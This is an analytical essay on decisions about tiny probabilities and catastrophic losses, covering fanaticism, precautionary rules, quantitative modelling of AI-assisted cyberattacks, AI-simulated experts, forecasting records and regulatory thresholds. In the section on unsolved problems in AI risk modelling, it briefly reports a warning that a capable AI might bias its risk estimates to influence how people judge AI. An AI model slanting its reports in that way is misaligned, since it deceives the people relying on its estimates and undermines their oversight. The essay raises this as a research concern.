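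People who use cutoffs are also open to money pumps, because a probability can rise above the cutoff as they learn more. Kosonen illustrates this with a closely related rule and two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays a great prize for guessing all seven numbers, and ticket B pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. Suppose A's chance is too small to count but B's is not. You hold B, and if you guess five numbers correctly, someone will offer to swap it for A. By then A's chance will be large enough to count, so you would accept. But A looks worthless to you now, so you pay to prevent the offer, even though you could keep B for free by refusing the swap.

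### Should tiny chances of vast stakes decide?

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a large enough possible benefit can make any gamble better than a modest certain good, however small the chance of winning. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts this view for moral decisions. In one of his examples, $2,000 can buy either bednets that will certainly save one life or research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He agrees that choosing the research seems absurd, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities, citing a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. He replies to Monton that the state of the world depends on countless decisions by different people, so long shots can do good overall even if no single person lives to see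 it.

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to show why rejecting fanaticism is difficult. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Then he offers 100 years, with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die almost at once.

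There are only two ways to avoid this result. The first, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, is to refuse at least one trade that multiplies the payoff enormously for a tiny increase in risk. The second is to give up transitivity and hold that each trade is an improvement but the last ticket is not better than the first. Anyone who does neither is reckless, in their terms, and under weak assumptions must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff.

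Timidity can also make a choice depend on events that have nothing to do with it. Suppose there is an upper limit to how good the world can be. Helping a million people then adds less value if the world already contains a great deal of good, including good that happened long ago. A government might therefore have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding on a policy. Wilkinson regards this as worse than fanaticism. Russell (2021) examined this argument and a related one in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, and Wilkinson replied in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that its premises can be defended.

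Others look for a middle position. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that some objections to rejecting fanaticism apply only to implausible versions of moderation, and that the rest are problems for fanatics too. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that a range of attitudes to extreme risks can be rational, and that only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite are irrational.

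For a disaster that costs $100 billion, the organisation can leave this dispute unsettled, because its break-even probability is 1 in 100,000. The dispute matters if the loss includes all future generations. If the organisation valued them at $10²¹, the $1 million safeguard would break even at 1 in a quadrillion. To justify rejecting the safeguard, an analyst's estimate of 1 in 10 quadrillion would have to be right to within a factor of ten, yet the chance of a flaw in the argument would be far larger than the estimate itself. Before buying the safeguard, the organisation would still need a reason to think that it reduces the danger more than it adds to it, because a flawed argument could miss harm from using the safeguard as well as harm from going without it.

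### Precautionary rules

Many international treaties since the 1980s have included some version of the precautionary principle. In the version given in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017), if an activity can lead to a catastrophe for health or the environment, people should take measures to prevent it even before science has fully established cause and effect. This is a sensible answer to demands for proof, because the first clear proof that an unprecedented disaster can happen might be the disaster itself.

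Taken literally, the principle sets no limit on how many possible disasters to guard against, which was Tetlock's objection to guarding against every catastrophe story. Suppose the organisation can imagine fifty $100 billion disasters, each with a probability of 1 in a million a year and each preventable for $1 million a year. Guarding against all of them would cost $50 million a year and prevent an expected annual loss of $5 million.

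The principle can also require and forbid the same precaution. If the safeguard is a chemical system that might itself cause a catastrophe, the organisation has to install it to prevent one possible disaster and ban it to prevent another. The extra road deaths after September 11 show that a precaution's own risks can be real and easy to overlook. The contradiction comes from considering one danger at a time, and an expected-loss calculation that left out the harm from the safeguard would go just as wrong. But to weigh both dangers, the organisation needs some idea of their relative probabilities, which the principle does not supply.

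A more usable version specifies how much evidence is enough to act. For example, the organisation might act only when there is a plausible mechanism for the disaster and the precaution carries no comparable danger. This limits the number of scenarios it has to act on, although deciding whether a mechanism is plausible still requires a rough judgement of probability.

Boyer-Kassem examines a more theoretical objection by the philosopher Martin Peterson, who argued in 2006 that the principle is inconsistent with other requirements of rational choice and therefore can't serve as a decision rule. Even if Peterson is right, an organisation could use the principle to decide which dangers deserve study, and another rule to decide what to spend.

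### Actions that need no precise probability

Some actions make sense over such a wide range of probabilities that the organisation doesn't have to choose one of these rules. The easiest such action is often one that it can later reverse. Suppose an inspection next year will show whether the yearly probability of disaster is 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000. The organisation can commit to the safeguard for ten years at $1 million a year, wait a year without protection, or rent the safeguard for a year at $1.3 million and then decide whether to continue at the normal price. If the two probabilities are equally likely, renting has an expected ten-year cost of $6.25 million, compared with $10 million for either alternative. Renting remains the cheapest choice as long as the chance of the higher probability is between about 12% and 96%.

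The organisation can also limit its largest possible loss. If the size of the disaster depends on how much dangerous material is on the site, keeping a tenth as much might reduce the largest loss from $100 billion to $10 billion. The safeguard's break-even probability would rise to 1 in 10,000, so an estimate of 1 in a million would have to be too low by a factor of 100, rather than ten, to change the choice. Such a physical limit also removes much of the uncertainty about how large extreme losses could be. Splitting the original amount among ten sites is less effective. If each site has the same probability of disaster as the original, the expected loss stays the same, and a common cause could still produce the full $100 billion loss.

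Finally, the organisation can buy information, provided that some possible finding would change its choice. In the earlier example of two protections, the yearly probability of disaster is 1 in a million if they fail independently and 21 in a million if 2% of each one's failures have a shared cause. A $50,000 inspection would show which is true, and it is worth its cost if the chance of a shared cause is between about 5% and 94%. Outside that range the organisation should skip the inspection, declining the safeguard if the chance is lower and buying it if the chance is higher.

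## Do assessments of catastrophic risk from AI share these weaknesses?

Some estimates of catastrophic risk from AI come from models that split a scenario, such as a ransomware attack, into steps and multiply together the numbers for each step. These models have many of the weaknesses of other estimates built by multiplication. Other estimates are single judgements about the whole outcome, such as the experts' median estimate in the 2022 tournament of a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. People disagree widely about these judgements, and nobody has a track record on such questions. Those are bigger problems than tiny numbers, since most of the judgements are 1% or more.

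### How an AI risk model works

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method that the organisation SaferAI developed and tested mainly on cyberattacks. It starts from a simple product:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The yearly harm is $10 million. If AI increases the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success by half, and doubles the chance of success, the yearly harm rises to $67.5 million.

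The chance of success is itself a product of several probabilities, because an attacker has to get into a network, run malicious software there, avoid detection and so on, and a failure at any step ends the attack. The analysts first use past incidents to estimate every number for a world without AI. To estimate how each number changes when attackers use AI, they rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They ask experts, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had an AI system that could solve coding tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts answer for about five tasks of rising difficulty, each time giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. When a company releases a new AI system, the analysts can then turn its benchmark results into a risk estimate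 without questioning the experts again.

A Monte Carlo simulation carries the uncertainty in the inputs through to the result. A computer draws a random value for each input from a distribution fitted to the experts' answers, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a distribution of yearly harm instead of a single figure.

No data connect a benchmark score to what criminals achieve with AI, so that part of the model depends on judgement. Murray and colleagues tested one of the experts who reviewed their estimates for a world without AI. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities he had to check, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. An attentive reviewer can evidently catch a planted error when he can compare it with past incidents, but errors he shares with the analysts would be harder to notice.

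### Nine experts and a ransomware attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited to provide estimates, nine accepted. A single scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert, so these experts covered only one, ransomware attacks on small firms. They gave their estimates in two rounds, with a workshop led by superforecasters in between.

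The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no such limit. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The experts also differed in how well they allowed for disagreement. Some gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, but for others the two were almost unrelated (the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8).

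For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, answer as five invented specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which human experts also estimated, the simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies three quantities, so if two of them were 70% lower, the total would be 11 times lower, and if all three were, it would be 37 times lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk did differ by more than a factor of ten in places, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

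In two scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the risk. Murray and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the study uses a distribution with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, whose mean is

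(a + 4m + b) / 6.

If the most likely value is 10, the mean is 23.5 when the limits are 1 and 100, but 10 when they are 5 and 15. Overconfidence that sets the upper limit too low can therefore make risk appear to have fallen.

This distribution has a maximum, so it also leaves out rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues think damage per attack probably has a fat tail, and that analysts should model the tail separately instead of relying on experts to allow for it. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but think the results can help people compare risks.

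### How errors multiply

The effect of multiplying uncertain steps is easy to see in the safeguard decision. Suppose the $100 billion disaster requires six steps, and the organisation estimates the yearly probability of the first and the conditional probability of each later one at 1 in 10. The product is 1 in a million. Now suppose each estimate is wrong by a factor of two:

| True step probabilities | Probability of disaster | Expected loss per year | Choice |
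|---|---|---|---|
| All as estimated | 1 in a million | $0.1 million | decline |
| All twice as high | 64 in a million | $6.4 million | buy |
| Each equally likely to be double or half, independently | 3.8 in a million on average | $0.38 million | decline |
| Equally likely to be all double or all half | 32 in a million on average | $3.2 million | buy |

Independent errors partly cancel. Six errors of a factor of two typically combine to a factor of 2^√6, or a little over 5, and there is only about a 3% chance that all six go in the same direction. If the errors share a source, such as an expert who underestimates attackers in general, they combine to a factor of 64.

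A simulation that draws each step independently will produce the result in the third row even if the fourth row is correct. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by taking all the inputs for each draw from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about every step produces a pessimistic total. But their simulation cannot show an error that all nine experts share.

### What AI risk modellers have not solved

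*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list obstacles to reliable models. One is that most current models assume their inputs are independent, although AI abilities tend to improve together. For example, a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

Suppose an attack has four steps. A tenth of attackers have a capable AI system and succeed at each step 82% of the time, while the rest succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate across all attackers is 10% per step. Multiplying those averages gives an overall success rate of 1 in 10,000, but 4.5% of attacks succeed, about 450 times as many. To avoid this mistake, the cyber study asks for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. In this example the right answer for the second step is 68%, because most attackers who get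 past the first step have the capable system. An expert who answers 10% again has overlooked that condition. Modelling the correlations directly is laborious, because five inputs have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs have 45.

The models are also static. They describe one attack against one set of defences, while real defenders respond and attackers change their methods, sometimes within a single attack. The models also cover only some of the ways that AI could cause harm, so workshop participants suggested treating the results of many current methods as lower bounds. Like the result of testing a language model on only one kind of query, a lower bound could justify buying a safeguard but not declining it. It could justify buying one only if the model doesn't overestimate the risk from the scenarios it includes. The cyber study leaves out some scenarios and may overstate the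 risk from those it includes, because it assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't adopt new defences.

Nobody can check these assessments against the catastrophes they describe, because those haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare how well novices do a task with and without access to an AI system. Such a study could test one step in the model, but as attackers adopt AI, it gets harder to establish the baseline, which is how often they would have succeeded without it.

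There is even less data on biological weapons. Cybersecurity experts can consult decades of records of breaches and software flaws, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biosecurity has no comparable database of attacks. Biosecurity experts have to reason mostly about attacks that have never occurred.

AI-simulated experts are cheap enough to fill in thousands of missing numbers, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the danger being estimated comes from the same kind of system that produces the estimates. A more capable system might bias its answers if it recognised that they would affect how people judge AI.

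Many of the workshop's participants favored building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. If the models give different estimates of the total harm but rank the possible precautions in the same order, a decision maker may be able to use the ranking. Weather forecasters combine models in a similar way and get well-calibrated probabilities, but they weight each model by how well it has predicted past weather. AI risk models have no such track record, and several models that rely on the same experts and benchmarks could produce similar results because they share an error.

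### The case against using the probabilities in policy

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. They gave all 24 more than a 5% chance even with practical precautions. Their examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion.

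A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, so a $100 billion loss would mean an expected loss of $2.1 billion a year. A $1 million safeguard would pay for itself if it reduced just one of these risks by one part in 2,100. Halving the experts' estimates would make little difference to the case for the safeguard. But if the 18 risks were independent, there would be an 85% chance of at least one such catastrophe within five years, so anyone using the figures needs to know how much the risks overlap. The experts may also have been using 5% or 10% to mean "unlikely", as people tend to do when they answer in percentages.

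Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on numbers like these. They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from similar drivers, but no past case resembles human extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids they have never observed, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency. There is no such theory of how technology and governments will develop. The third is personal judgement, but in the 2022 tournament well-informed people's estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more.

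Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't show whose judgement to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect the difference with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

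This result depends on the mix of questions. In their example, only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so nearly all the forecasts are uninformative. Suppose someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that really had a chance of 1 in a million. Almost certainly none would happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore be enough to identify a forecaster who always exaggerates the probability of rare events. But this would not show that the same person exaggerates the risk from AI, so the objection about past cases still stands.

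Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that under the logarithmic score, a forecast that is far too low can lose much more than one that is far too high, which pushes an unsure forecaster toward the top of their range. More precisely, they explain in a footnote, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of their range, while what people intuitively mean by a belief may be closer to the median. The mean is the right number to report for a decision based on expected loss.

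In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates makes a similar complaint about averages. The essay splits the path to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI into steps whose probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and argues that means are misleading in such cases. Its best estimate of the risk is 1.6%, and it concludes that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. These figures may describe well where the true risk probably lies, but they are not the ones to use in deciding whether to pay for a precaution.

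The argument about legitimacy applies whether or not the estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government owes the public an explanation when it restricts people's freedom, especially when the restriction burdens some people more than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. They argue that a government can't justify such a ban with a number that the forecaster can't explain. They don't object to companies using forecasts privately, or to forecasts of more ordinary matters such as AI's economic effects.

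### Which policies depend on the number

Defenders of the probabilities reply that people who refuse to state a number still rely on one implicitly. A government that rejects a precaution because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below the break-even point, even if nobody has calculated that point. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a figure themselves when they say that a 15% chance of doom is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling "techno-optimist", which puts the optimist's figure at about 0.015%. A decision does imply a limit on the probability, but that does not answer the original complaint, which was about whether anyone's estimate is accurate.

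Another reply is that many choices don't depend on the exact figure. To test this, suppose a government values the lives of the 8 billion people now alive at $10 million each, so that extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. It is considering two policies, with costs and effects invented for this example. Testing AI systems before release would cost $100 million a year and remove 1% of the extinction risk. Halting the development of more capable AI would cost $5 trillion a year and remove half. Using the break-even formula C / (rL), testing breaks even at

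$100 million / (0.01 × $80 quadrillion) = 1 in 8 million a year,

and halting breaks even at 1 in 8,000. The table spreads each estimate evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100:

| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Per year | Testing | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (experts' median in 2022) | 1 in 2,600 | adopt | adopt |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median in 2022) | 1 in 20,000 | adopt | reject |
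| 0.015% (the optimist's figure above) | 1 in 520,000 | adopt | reject |
| 1 in 30 million (public's median, asked as "1 in X") | 1 in 2.3 billion | reject | reject |

The reply holds for testing, where estimates that differ by a factor of 200 lead to the same choice, but not for halting, where the choice depends on whether the experts or the superforecasters are right. The disagreement matters more for policies with greater drawbacks.

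The result also depends on r, the share of the risk that a policy removes, and there is even less evidence about that. If testing removes only one part in 100,000 of the risk, it breaks even at a probability of 1 in 8,000, the same as halting. A cheap policy is worth adopting across a wide range of probabilities only if someone can show that it works. Halting might increase the risk, in which case no probability would justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development probably would increase the risk, but their doubts about other people's forecasts apply to this judgement too, because it also concerns an unprecedented situation.

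They propose that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A precaution whose only benefit is to prevent a catastrophe would fail this test however cheap it was, because it does no good if the risk is negligible. The $1 million safeguard would therefore fail whatever the probability of catastrophe. The test works well for policies with everyday benefits, such as better computer security, but for policies without them it amounts to setting the probability to zero.

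For estimates of 1% or more, some of the corrections needed for a 1 in a million event hardly matter. If an organisation thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument behind a 3% estimate is flawed, and would estimate 1% without that argument, the corrected figure is 2.8%. A 3% estimate can be at most 33 times too low but thousands of times too high, so overestimation is the greater concern when considering an expensive policy.

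### What forecasts of AI progress show

Forecasts of AI's abilities resolve quickly enough to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of them with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts in the table were higher than most people's:

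| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% solved by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
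| Solving an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Some forecasters did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the median was 62% and the result was 82%. Cybench is one of the two benchmarks behind the SaferAI cyber models. The models' estimates for the best AI of the time assumed a system that solved 55% of Cybench, so those estimates were out of date within months.

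The misses in Todd's table have a common cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, and many of his own forecasts assumed a trend halfway between the old one and the new one. Someone who got that one question wrong would have been too low on most of the measures.

Such errors mainly affect one part of an estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will exist by some date, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is 3%. If progress has been so fast that the first number should be 90%, the total rises to 9%. It can't exceed 10% unless the second number rises too, and that number depends on how such systems behave and how people respond. The record of benchmark forecasts provides almost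 no evidence about either. Forecasters who already expected fast progress have no reason to raise their estimates.

AI's abilities can also grow faster than their effects. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by now. Forecasters who underestimated AI's test results were therefore not always wrong about its effects.

The record weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who gives the extinction estimates some weight should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The superforecasters' predictions of AI progress were less accurate than the experts', and their lower risk estimates depend partly on their expectations about progress. This is a reason to give their estimates less weight, but it doesn't show that the experts' higher ones are right. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy had no significant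 correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

### Thresholds in company frameworks and law

Some industries state the risk they will accept as a probability. Murray and colleagues, in their paper on method, cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Nobody can confirm such a rate by waiting, so engineers have to calculate it from the failure rates of parts and a good understanding of how the parts interact. AI developers don't have comparable failure rates or a good understanding of how the parts of their systems interact.

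The large AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use a different kind of threshold, which requires a company to take specific precautions if tests show that a system has a certain dangerous ability. Murray and colleagues object that an ability is only a source of risk, and that such a threshold doesn't show how likely harm is or how much a precaution reduces it. Jackson and colleagues add that the wording is often vague, as when a company promises to act if a system gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. But a company can at least test for an ability. If a framework instead set a limit on expected yearly damage, the estimates of the human and simulated experts in the ransomware study could have differed by more than a factor of ten, leaving them to disagree about whether a system had passed the limit.

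The laws that Jackson and colleagues summarise come closer to describing harm, but they give no probabilities. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't define "plausibly", which could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. A $1 million safeguard that prevented a $1 billion loss would break even at 1 in 1,000, so it would be worth buying at the first probability but not at the second. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and to report critical incidents. The European Union's AI Act bans some systems as an "unacceptable risk", and its code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model their risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define these.

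Adding a number would not be enough unless the rule also defined the event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the same harm can look rare or common depending on the definition. A harm that is extremely unlikely in any one conversation with a language model can be almost certain to happen at least once over a year of conversations. The rule would also have to specify which estimate to use when the probability is uncertain. If 10,000 test conversations show no harm, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound, by the rule of three, is 3 in 10,000, so a regulator could reach opposite conclusions from the same test depending on which bound it used.

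Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, outline how a system based on probabilities might work. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. They think AI needs such guarantees too, but say that developers can't yet provide strong ones because they don't understand their systems well enough.

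*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests acting when a chosen percentile of the simulated risk passes a limit. This is cautious for many distributions. If the median is 1 in a million and the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, the 95th percentile is 44 in a million, about three times the mean. But a percentile does not reflect how large the risks above it are. Suppose a model gives a 96% chance that a $100 billion disaster is impossible and a 4% chance that its yearly probability is 1 in 1,000. The 95th percentile is zero, so a rule based on it would never require action, although the mean is 40 in a million and the expected loss is $4 million a year.
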